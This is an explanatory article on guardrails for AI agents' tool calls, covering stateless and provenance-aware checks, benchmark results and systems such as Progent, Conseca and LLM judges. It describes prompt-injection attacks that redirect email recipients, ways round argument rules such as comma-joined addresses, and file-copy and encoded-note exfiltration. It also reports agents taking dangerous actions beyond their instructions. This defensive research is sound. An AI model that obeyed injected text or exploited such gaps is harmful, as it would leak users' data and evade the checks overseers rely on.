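# Provenance-aware guardrails and stateless call inspection in AI agents

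## Tool calls, injected instructions and the point where a guardrail acts

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can take actions such as searching the web, opening files, sending email and paying bills. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a named function with given arguments. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow, block, change or escalate a tool call before it takes effect. A stateless guardrail judges the call by its text, using rules fixed beforehand. A provenance-aware guardrail also considers where each argument came from and whether that source is allowed to determine it. Provenance, or lineage, is the record of the sources behind a value, through every intermediate step. Developers need guardrails chiefly because an outsider can plant text in the material an agent reads that changes what the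 agent does next.

### One turn of an agent

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool use into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The model returns a tool call containing the tool's name, its arguments as named values in JSON (a plain-text data format), and an identifier that links the later result to the call. The application, rather than the model, runs the matching code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more calls. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same arrangement, with the developer's code running the function and passing the output back.

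*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail named PACT, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the web page evil.com and email the summary to boss@company.com. Suppose the agent has two tools, web_fetch(url) and send_email(recipient, body). The context, meaning everything the model works from, starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model proposes web_fetch with the address of the page. The host program, the ordinary software around the model, runs that call, appends the text of the page to the context and queries the model again. The model then proposes send_email, with boss@company.com as the recipient and the summary as the body. The host sends the message and appends a confirmation, and the model writes a closing line to the user.

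In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the agent loop as an algorithm with three possible actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with a response. They stress that the application is responsible for whether a requested call is executed. The guardrail acts at dispatch, the moment when a proposed call is about to run. The host then holds the call as data, a name and a list of arguments, which ordinary code can inspect. Dispatch is also the last chance to stop an action such as sending an email. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor around agents, points out that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible once the host sends it.

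OpenAI's guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For instance, code should supply an order number from an earlier menu. The stated purpose is to reduce the model's work, but this also helps security, because instructions injected through a web page cannot make the model change an argument it never writes.

### Text that steers the next call

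The risk begins with the second query, when the context first includes text from whoever wrote evil.com as well as from the developer and the user. At every iteration, the host serialises the whole conversation into a single prompt string. The messages have roles (system, user, assistant, tool), but Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo* that language models work directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. A sentence on the page that asks for the summary to go to a different address can therefore affect the model much as the user's own sentence does.

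Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that a stranger could attack a model remotely by placing prompts in material it was likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on applications they built themselves. In the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, page text that the user couldn't see still affected the model. Injected text could also control whether and how an application called other APIs, and a short injection could direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers compare processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

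In the email example, a successful injection turns the second call into send_email with the attacker's address as the recipient. The tool is the one the user wanted, both arguments are well formed, and the body may be a good summary, but the recipient is wrong. This is why Fan and colleagues locate the danger in authority-bearing arguments, those that decide where an action goes or what it does, rather than in the mere presence of untrusted text. The task requires the page to supply the body, but the page should not supply the recipient.

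An attack need not contain an instruction. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate class in which the attacker plants ordinary-looking data, such as a value that ends up in a sensitive financial parameter. A filter for suspicious commands would miss such data, but a check on the parameter's origin could still catch it.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training or prompting a model to ignore injected instructions can be enough, because a model cannot verify whether a claim of authority is genuine from content that arrives through a memory channel. The prompt-level defences in the paper's tests worked for some models and not others, and attackers could bypass them. A monitor outside the model did better on the narrow questions it could decide. It rejected all 750 forged,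 tampered, replayed or unsigned records and allowed no deletions outside the permitted scope in 1,350 sandbox trials. The paper presents this as a result about correctness, since the checks are deterministic by construction. Within the permitted scope, however, 31 of 42 trials that misused the agent's legitimate permissions still ended in a deletion.

### What the attacker controls

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the running agent. An external adversary can only alter material that the agent may retrieve, a user-level adversary can write into its input, and an internal adversary can reach its components. Most researchers who study guardrails for tool calls assume an external adversary. Costa and colleagues, for example, trust the user's messages, the model, the system messages and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools obtain from untrusted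 sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. Fan and colleagues also trust the monitor, its rules and the software that carries provenance.

Trusting the model here means assuming only that nobody has tampered with it. A hijacked model may still propose any call. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for authorising agents' actions, states that the monitor should block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The agent may submit calls for execution, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals.

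These assumptions leave out a lot. Costa and colleagues exclude malicious text in a tool's description from their model, while Kim and colleagues count it among the external adversary's methods, so the meaning of "external attacker" varies between papers. Trusting a tool also doesn't make its output trustworthy. *Agenra* notes that a reliable retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote, and that a compromised directory can return a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly. Models also make mistakes without an attacker. Costa and colleagues mention misread intentions and unnecessary calls, whose consequences can look much like those of an attack.

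### The reference monitor

The check at dispatch should be what computer security calls a reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether a subject, such as a program or user, may perform an operation on an object, such as a file. The usual citation is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Three requirements define a reference monitor: every access must pass through it, no attacker may be able to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

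For an agent, the second requirement means protecting both the monitor and the path by which calls reach the tools. *Agenra* addresses the third with a compiled core whose functions carry machine-checked proofs. The first is harder to meet than it looks because, as *Kairos* points out, a monitor at dispatch receives only the actions that the agent declares. If a call starts a script, the call contains the command but not everything the script then does. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor lower down, where the host exchanges data with the outside, but concedes that a monitor there can only approximate the provenance that authorisation often depends on.

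Such a monitor protects two properties of data. Integrity is how far one can trust that an attacker has not shaped a value, and confidentiality concerns who may learn it. The two vary independently. The text of a public web page has low integrity and is not secret, a search result from a company database may be both reliable and confidential, and a stranger's email in the user's inbox can be both untrustworthy and private. An injection that emails the inbox to an attacker violates both properties in one call, because the attacker chose the recipient and the body is confidential.

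### Two kinds of verdict

The difference between the two kinds of guardrail lies in their inputs:

- stateless verdict = *f*(tool, arguments, fixed rules)
- lineage verdict = *g*(tool, arguments, source of each argument, fixed rules)

A value's sources are everything that contributed to it, so a summary of a web page still has the page as a source. In the email example, the recipient comes from the user, and the body comes from evil.com through the model. A suitable rule for send_email would accept a body from any source but a recipient only from the user.

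A stateless check inspects only the call itself, so under the same rules it gives identical calls the same verdict. Suppose one user asks an agent to send a summary to press@example.org, and another user's agent picks up that address from an instruction injected into a page. The two calls can be identical, but a lineage check can allow the first and block the second because it tracks where the address came from. A stateless check may still catch the attack if its rules forbid that address for everyone, but it would block the first user's call too.

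*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a more general frame that covers both. Its monitor keeps a state, decides on each request from that state, the tool and the arguments, and updates the state after each step. A stateless check is the special case in which the state never changes. Rules over call history use a record of earlier steps; in the paper's example, certain tools are withdrawn after the agent has read something untrusted. A lineage check records the sources of the values in use. In the version by Fan and colleagues, the verdict depends on the provenance accumulated so far, the current call and the rules for that tool, but not on future calls, so the monitor can give it at dispatch.

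Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a flat log may record a page retrieval followed by an email without showing whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning. They write that a provenance-aware guardrail can check, before a tool call runs, whether the tool is authorised, whether the user intended the call, whether the arguments are well formed, where sensitive fields came from, and whether the call complies with policy. Much of this can be checked without lineage, but finding the origin of sensitive fields requires it. Lineage takes work to obtain because the model writes each argument as fresh text with no source attached.

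### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these guardrails use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates stateful applications, including a bank, a travel agency, a Slack chat, and a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. A user task is a request such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application and plants the attack where the agent will encounter it while doing the user task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the planted strings are inside realistic content, such as the body of an email.

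The benchmark uses three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of task-injection pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Fixed code computes all three from the agent's output and the state of the environment, because a language model acting as judge might also follow the injected instructions. In 2024, the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Weak models looked safer than they were because they often failed at the attacker's task too.

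An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate and a description of the attacks tested. *CT0* (2026) reports a run on 32 tasks with two fixed injections each, in which the unguarded agent carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked episodes. A guard that matched fixed text patterns reduced that to zero, but the agent then completed the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked episodes, compared with 42 without the guard. With a learned guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 of the 32 benign tasks, one fewer than with no guard. Blocking two fixed injections is also weak evidence that a guard would stop an attacker who can rewrite them, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark to accept new, adaptive attacks.

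Papers also count differently, so their percentages are hard to compare directly. The original release had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and the whole increase is in the workspace application, which went from 240 pairs to 560. *SecOPD* also describes utility under attack simply as success on the user's task, so one run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack, which the original definition rules out. *SecPO* (2026) runs its adaptive attacks on 80 selected pairs. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs, for 910 trials. It separates strict success, where the attacker's goal is achieved with the right arguments, from a relaxed count that includes botched attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a pair as broken if any attack in a set succeeds, which gives a higher figure than averaging over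 the same attacks.

Fan and colleagues used the benchmark's 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, so each injection task accounts for 3.7 points of their security score. Models with no defence scored between 88.9% and 96.3%, meaning at most three attacks succeeded, which leaves very little room for a guardrail to improve security. The benchmark also has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some injections overwrite information the user's task depends on, such as the contents of the bill to be paid, so no agent can complete the task, whatever guardrail it uses.

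## How a stateless check judges a tool call

A stateless check compares a proposed call with fixed rules. The comparison is simple, but it is harder to decide who writes the rules, how narrow to make them, and whether anything the agent reads can change them.

### From interception to log entry

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check that developers can add to an existing agent with two lines of code and no other changes to the agent's code. Those lines load a library that modifies the client software connecting the agent to its language model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the call and sends its name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway.

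A stateless check usually starts by validating the call against the tool's schema. For send_email, the schema might require one recipient and one body, both strings, and reject any other argument. JSON Schema, a common format for tool schemas, can also restrict values, for instance to a list of permitted strings or to numbers below a maximum. It can express permissions as well as the structure of a call, and AEGIS uses it for its policies.

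Before it applies those policies, the AEGIS gateway collects the strings in the arguments and compares them with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as database commands slipped into a query or paths to password files. It searches nested arguments to a depth of 32 levels and stops at 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it flags the call as suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by burying text deeper. The arguments matter more than the tool's name, because a call to a tool with a harmless name can still carry a dangerous command.

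Next, the check applies rules that can refer to the tool, the caller and the argument values. The host has to supply the caller's identity, since a hijacked model could write any name into an argument. AEGIS then returns a verdict of allow, block or pending. A pending verdict suspends the agent while the library checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a person has decided.

Finally, the gateway writes the call and the verdict to a log. AEGIS signs each entry and links it to the one before by a hash, a short fingerprint of the data:

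- *h*ₙ = SHA-256(*data*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

Altering an entry later breaks the chain from that point on, which an auditor can detect. One part of the gateway, the limit of 100 requests a minute for each agent, does depend on earlier calls because it requires a running count.

On 500 harmless calls, AEGIS raised six false alarms, all on legitimate database queries whose conditions contained an "or" and so resembled a known attack. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues compiled from documented techniques, which shows that the patterns cover the techniques they target. The researchers acknowledge that new variants may get through. A pattern scan also cannot distinguish the right email address from the wrong one without a rule about recipients.

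### A rule for send_email

Developers can write such rules in a general policy language and leave the evaluation to an existing engine. Two common choices are Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, and Open Policy Agent, an engine that evaluates rules in a language called Rego. A rule in the style of Cedar might read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"report-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_email",
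  resource
)
when {
  context.recipient like "*@company.com"
};
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the context holds the arguments. The bare word "resource" matches anything. Cedar denies by default, refusing any request that no permit rule matches, so if this is the only rule, the agent can use no other tool. A matching forbid rule would override the permission. In Rego, the policy author states the default on a separate line, and the engine receives the call as a JSON document. If the host adds provenance labels to that document, Rego rules can use them too, but something must first produce the labels.

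Suppose the report-assistant agent proposes three calls:

1. **send_email to boss@company.com.** The agent, the tool and the address all match, so the engine allows the call.
2. **send_email to eve@evil.com.** The address does not match and no other rule permits the call, so the engine blocks it.
3. **send_email to "eve@evil.com,boss@company.com".** The string ends in @company.com, so the engine allows the call. If the mail tool splits its recipient field at commas, Eve gets the summary.

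A schema that accepts exactly one address would have rejected the third call before the rule ran. Replacing the pattern with a list of full addresses would also stop it, but someone would have to maintain the list. The current rule permits every address in the company, including those of people the user never meant to write to.

Overly broad permissions like this are common in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% with rules that allow, for example, any Python command, which it regards as practically equivalent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same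 Python rule among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI. People write such rules to avoid interruptions, but the rules exempt the most powerful commands from checking.

### Writing the rules for each request

A fixed rule also has trouble with the variety of user requests. Sending an email is expected when the user asks for it, but suspicious when the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a framework in which a language model writes a new policy for every request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies, and any context the developer has declared trustworthy, but not the text of emails or files. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so an instruction injected later may change the actions the agent proposes but not the policy they are checked against.

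In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work email and answer anything urgent. The generated policy forbids delete_email altogether. It permits send_email if the sender matches "alice", the recipient matches an address at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". Each entry includes a plain-English reason so that a person can audit it.

An auditor could easily miss that the pattern in this example is looser than its stated reason. The reason is that the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. It also accepts an address at work.com.evil.org, because Python's re.search function accepts a match anywhere in a string and the printed pattern does not mark where the address must end. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to confirm that reasons and constraints agree, and they suggest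 replacing regular expressions with something simpler.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on a simulated Linux machine with 20 tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five trials. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. A fixed policy that forbade every change completed none. They then planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The unguarded agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used a single planted message, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

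That exception shows the main limit of writing rules in advance. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy writer has to decide what to permit without seeing the email. It can either refuse the necessary actions or permit a wide range of them. Declaring more context trustworthy would help, but it would also give an attacker more places to hide instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to contain some.

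Conseca is stateless within a run because its policy is fixed once the agent starts and the enforcer checks each action independently of earlier ones. Multi-step attacks can exploit this gap.

### Rules that change during a run

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the same idea and then allow the rules to change. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on its arguments. It can also specify what happens to a blocked call: the system can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. For a call *c*, the decision is:

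- *c* is allowed if no forbid rule for that tool matches *c* and at least one allow rule does
- otherwise *c* is blocked

People can write these rules by hand, or a language model can draft them from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees anything an outsider could have written. If the initial policy then stays fixed, Progent is a stateless check. In this form it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Shi and colleagues also tested removing whole tools the task doesn't need, without checking arguments. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks, because a tool like send_email is often both necessary and dangerous.

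Progent's running example is a request that no fixed policy handles well. The user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The initial policy can permit little more than a search for that email. The email then asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. Progent therefore lets the policy writer propose new rules after a tool returns its result.

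At this point Progent is no longer stateless, because the monitor keeps its current policy as state. The verdict on a Slack message now depends on what the agent has already read, so the same call may fail at the first step and pass at the third.

Each update has two stages. The policy writer first decides whether the latest call could justify an update, and it makes this decision without seeing the result of the call. Only if the answer is yes does it read the result, which an attacker may have written, and draft a new policy. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions about all possible argument values, then compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the test is:

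- *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If it allows even one other call, the update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the three tools is an expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack handle, restricting messages to "alice" is a narrowing. Following an injected email's instruction to send the inbox to an outside address would require another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

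The set of allowed calls is guaranteed not to grow between approvals, but a smaller set can still be the wrong one. For example, the solver can confirm that restricting messages to "alice" removes permissions, but it has no information about whether the lookup returned the right handle.

The attack success rate also depends on who approves the expansions. Shi and colleagues' headline rate of 1.0% comes from a setting that accepted every expansion automatically, which they chose to represent a careless user. The result therefore reflects the policy writer's good judgement more than the solver's guarantee. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate further, and human review lowered it to zero. However, the human reviewer in that test followed a careful standard and was assumed to reject malicious addresses.

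Real reviewers are less reliable. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Progent would at least prompt reviewers less often, since only 6% of policy updates in its tests were expansions.

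*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that adversarial tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own constraints. With the solver in place, the constraints can be relaxed only if someone or something approves the expansion, so the objection is strongest where approval is automatic. Shi and colleagues criticise Conseca for generating policies without deterministic verification, but this matters less than it would for Progent because Conseca never revises a policy in response to untrusted text.

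### A language model as the judge

Rules on argument values cannot determine whether the user would want a particular file deleted, so some developers give the decision to a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a model that first makes a quick decision to allow or block, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block.

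The judge rules on one proposed action at a time, but its input also includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session, so it is not strictly stateless. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, which might persuade the judge to approve an action, and tool outputs, which might contain injected instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested. By August 2026, Anthropic had added facts about the environment to the judge's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work.

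OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar judge for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The judge receives a compact transcript that typically contains user messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks. Anthropic's judge does not see tool outputs, so, as Anthropic concedes, it cannot tell whether a job number came from a query or the agent made it up. Tool outputs give OpenAI's judge some evidence of where an argument came from, but they also expose it to text that an attacker may have written.

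Anthropic's most recent miss rates are from August 2026. In the experiment with human testers, the judge missed 11% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic.

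An earlier test used 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions by going beyond its instructions. The judge missed about nine of them (17%), though 52 actions are too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same judge blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Its quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

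Trębacz and colleagues report similar performance for OpenAI's judge, which denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. The judge denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. They attribute most of the additional misses to cases not serious enough to block.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the judge, because the attack success rate averaged 0.09% on Anthropic's latest models without the judge. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's judge, which OpenAI has since updated. Trębacz and colleagues say they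 don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

### Speed, audit and firm limits

Fixed rules are fast. On a local machine, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A typical language model response takes one to thirty seconds, according to Yuan and colleagues. Conseca takes a few seconds per request to write the policy, then enforces it without further model calls. A language model judge adds at least one model call for every action it reviews.

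Fixed rules are also easy to audit. An investigator can apply the same version of the rules to a logged call, get the same verdict, and point to the line that produced it. A model's written explanation of its verdict is less dependable evidence, because another run may produce a different verdict.

Developers can usually add such a check without redesigning the agent. Progent offers a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent, its model and its tools. To use it, the user only has to change the network addresses in the agent's settings. However, the proxy cannot inspect calls to tools built into the agent, and AEGIS misses any call that bypasses the client software it modifies. A check that is easy to install can therefore fail to meet the requirement that every access pass through the monitor.

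The case for fixed rules is clearest for actions that nobody should ever take. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that take priority over the policy for a particular task, so no later update can permit a call they explicitly forbid. Under Progent's procedure, the task policy decides any call that the permanent rules do not mention, although Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policies never allow more than the permanent rules alone would.

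Anthropic's Claude Code applies fixed rules before its model-based classifier for the same reason. According to its documentation, these deny rules block calls in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips permission checks. A persuasive prompt cannot get a call past such a rule, because no model takes part in the decision.

On ASB, a second benchmark for attacks on agents, Shi and colleagues found that automatically generated policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules based on human knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero. This depended on knowing in advance what to forbid, which is easier in a benchmark than in an office where new tools arrive every month.

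### An adaptive test of Progent

Nearly all these results come from attacks that existed before the defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues consider this a serious weakness in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They cite earlier research on twelve defences that filter text or train the model to resist injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. An out-of-band defence, which enforces its rules outside the model, might be harder to defeat, but few researchers had tested this independently.

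Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with policy updates on, so their results concern the version that changes its rules during a run. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications with every injection task. They then compared an undefended agent with Progent under a standard attack and under an adaptive one that targeted the model that updates the policy. They ran the study three times.

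| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack: mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, with mean success falling from 4.2% to 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues think this is probably because rewording the injection for the policy writer made it less persuasive to the agent. If so, the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In banking, attack success rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, though the researchers consider the difference too small to count as a bypass.

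The averages also include an application in which no attack succeeded even without a defence. For banking and Slack alone, the mean attack success rate was about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack. The result was repeatable across three runs with the same tasks and settings, but those runs did not test other tasks or a stronger model. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle.

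The defence also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so some of the drop may come from using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the policies. Their three adaptive attacks, also run with every expansion approved, raised attack success only slightly.

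Narisetty and colleagues name two stronger tests that they did not run. One would use access to the model's internals to optimise the attack. The other would pursue the attacker's goal using only calls that the policy already allows. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope.

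## What the call alone cannot show, and what call history adds

Two identical calls in one run can need different verdicts. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give the example of a coding agent that works through shell commands. The user's machine holds a sensitive inventory, data/servers.csv, and a harmless status report, scratch/report.txt. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload the report to api.github.com, but it must not send the inventory there. It proposes three commands, where curl uploads the contents of a file and cp copies one file over another:

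```
curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt
curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
```

The first upload is harmless. The copy then replaces the report with the inventory, so the second upload leaks the inventory. A stateless check has to give both uploads the same verdict, so it either lets the inventory leave the machine or stops the user from publishing the report.

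A check that sometimes changes its mind does no better. Suppose it blocks this command with probability *p*:

- chance of blocking the harmless upload = *p*
- chance of allowing the harmful upload = 1 − *p*

The two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is. If the command is the only input, a longer list of attack patterns or a more capable judge model may change *p* but not the sum.

### When the argument applies

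The argument assumes that the check must let the copy through. In the example, Sistla and colleagues' policy has no rule that matches the copy, so it allows it by default. A stateless rule could instead forbid any command that copies data/servers.csv, which would make the second upload safe. But that rule would also block harmless backups, and it would work only if the command revealed the copy. A Python script can read the inventory and write it to another file while the tool call contains only the script's name. The user has asked for local checks on the inventory, so a rule can't forbid reading it.

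This reasoning also depends on the tool's design. This upload refers to a file by name, so the data never appears in the call. If the tool took the text itself as an argument, as send_email takes a body, the two calls would differ and a stateless scan could look for lines from the inventory. An agent could still evade the scan by encoding those lines first.

The argument does not apply when someone can list the permitted values before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a user asks for a summary to be sent to boss@company.com, the request already names the recipient, so a rule written then stays correct for the whole run, whatever the agent reads later. Writing new rules for each request, as Conseca does, can even distinguish between the first section's two identical emails to press@example.org, because only one of the two users asked for that address.

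Some requests make such a list impossible. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent learns the recipient and the amount only by reading the transaction history. A stateless policy written beforehand must either let send_money pay anyone any amount or block the refund, because the correct verdict depends on something that happens during the run.

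### Twelve attacks and twelve benign workflows

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues tested how much this matters for coding agents in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026). They built 12 attacks and 12 benign programming workflows, each with five steps, and ran three kinds of check on them. Their stateless policy was an idealised version of Conseca. They configured it themselves, so a language model's drafting mistakes could not affect the result. It permitted five tools, six programs, the project's folders and two web domains, and it checked arguments against patterns.

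The second check was a simple history rule, a one-bit taint lock. Once the agent had read a sensitive file or any outside text, it blocked file changes, archive extraction, shell commands and web requests for the rest of the run. The third was the researchers' own system, which labels files and sessions separately for trust and secrecy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Check | Attacks blocked | Benign workflows blocked |
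|---|---|---|
| Idealised stateless policy | 8 of 12 (35–90%) | 0 of 12 (0–26%) |
| One-bit taint lock | 12 of 12 (74–100%) | 10 of 12 (52–98%) |
| Labels on files and sessions | 12 of 12 (74–100%) | 0 of 12 (0–26%) |

Two of the four attacks that got past the stateless policy depended on earlier steps. In one, text injected into a GitHub issue led the agent to run a shell program that the policy allowed. In the other, one agent read a secret and wrote an encoded form of it to notes.txt. A second agent then read the notes and posted them to a permitted domain. The policy allowed every call, and the last one was harmful only because the notes contained the encoded secret.

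The other two misses are weaker evidence for the argument, because they depended on file contents. One was an archive with an entry designed to unpack outside its folder, and the other was a file write whose data began with the signature of an executable program. A stateless check that inspected those contents could catch both. The researchers gave their own system guards that inspect file contents but gave the stateless policy none, so the comparison overstates what history alone contributes.

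The taint lock's failures are easier to interpret because all ten workflows it blocked began with outside text, such as a bug report, a review comment or a crash log. Once the agent had read this text, it could not edit the code or run the tests. Only two workflows finished, and both stayed entirely offline.

The intervals are wide because there are only 12 cases on each side, and the same researchers built the system and the test. The test cases are also structured calls rather than live sessions. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that provenance changes at explicit points in these cases, such as when the agent calls a function that summarises an issue. In a live session, a system would have to infer when the trust level of the data has changed.

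### Violations without an attacker

The same problem can arise when nobody is attacking. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) define a compositional policy violation as a run in which every step satisfies the policy applied to it, while the run as a whole violates the policy that governs it. The definition has three conditions:

- each step has a policy that covers only that step
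- each step does its job correctly under that policy
- the whole sequence breaks a policy defined for the workflow

The main example comes from commercial insurance. A company requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. An agent reads the first loss record and finds $210,000 in losses. The referral check compares this figure with the limit and correctly sends the account for an automatic quote. Another agent then processes a later document with a further claim of $75,000. The total is now $285,000, but the referral check has already run, so the company issues the quote without a manager's review.

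Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering. The step with the referral rule ran before the final total existed, and the step that produced that total had no such rule. They agree that running the check last works for a single quantity, but in a longer workflow, losses, premiums and exposure may become final at different points, so no one position suits every check. A check that adds up figures from earlier steps is also no longer stateless.

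The taxonomy has three other types. In a cumulative sum violation, an agent makes three $90 purchases, each under the $100 per-purchase limit, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit. Authority creep happens when several components each make a permitted judgement that removes an item from a count, until the count is too low to trigger a review. Context collapse happens when each agent accurately summarises what it received, but the successive summaries drift from the original case.

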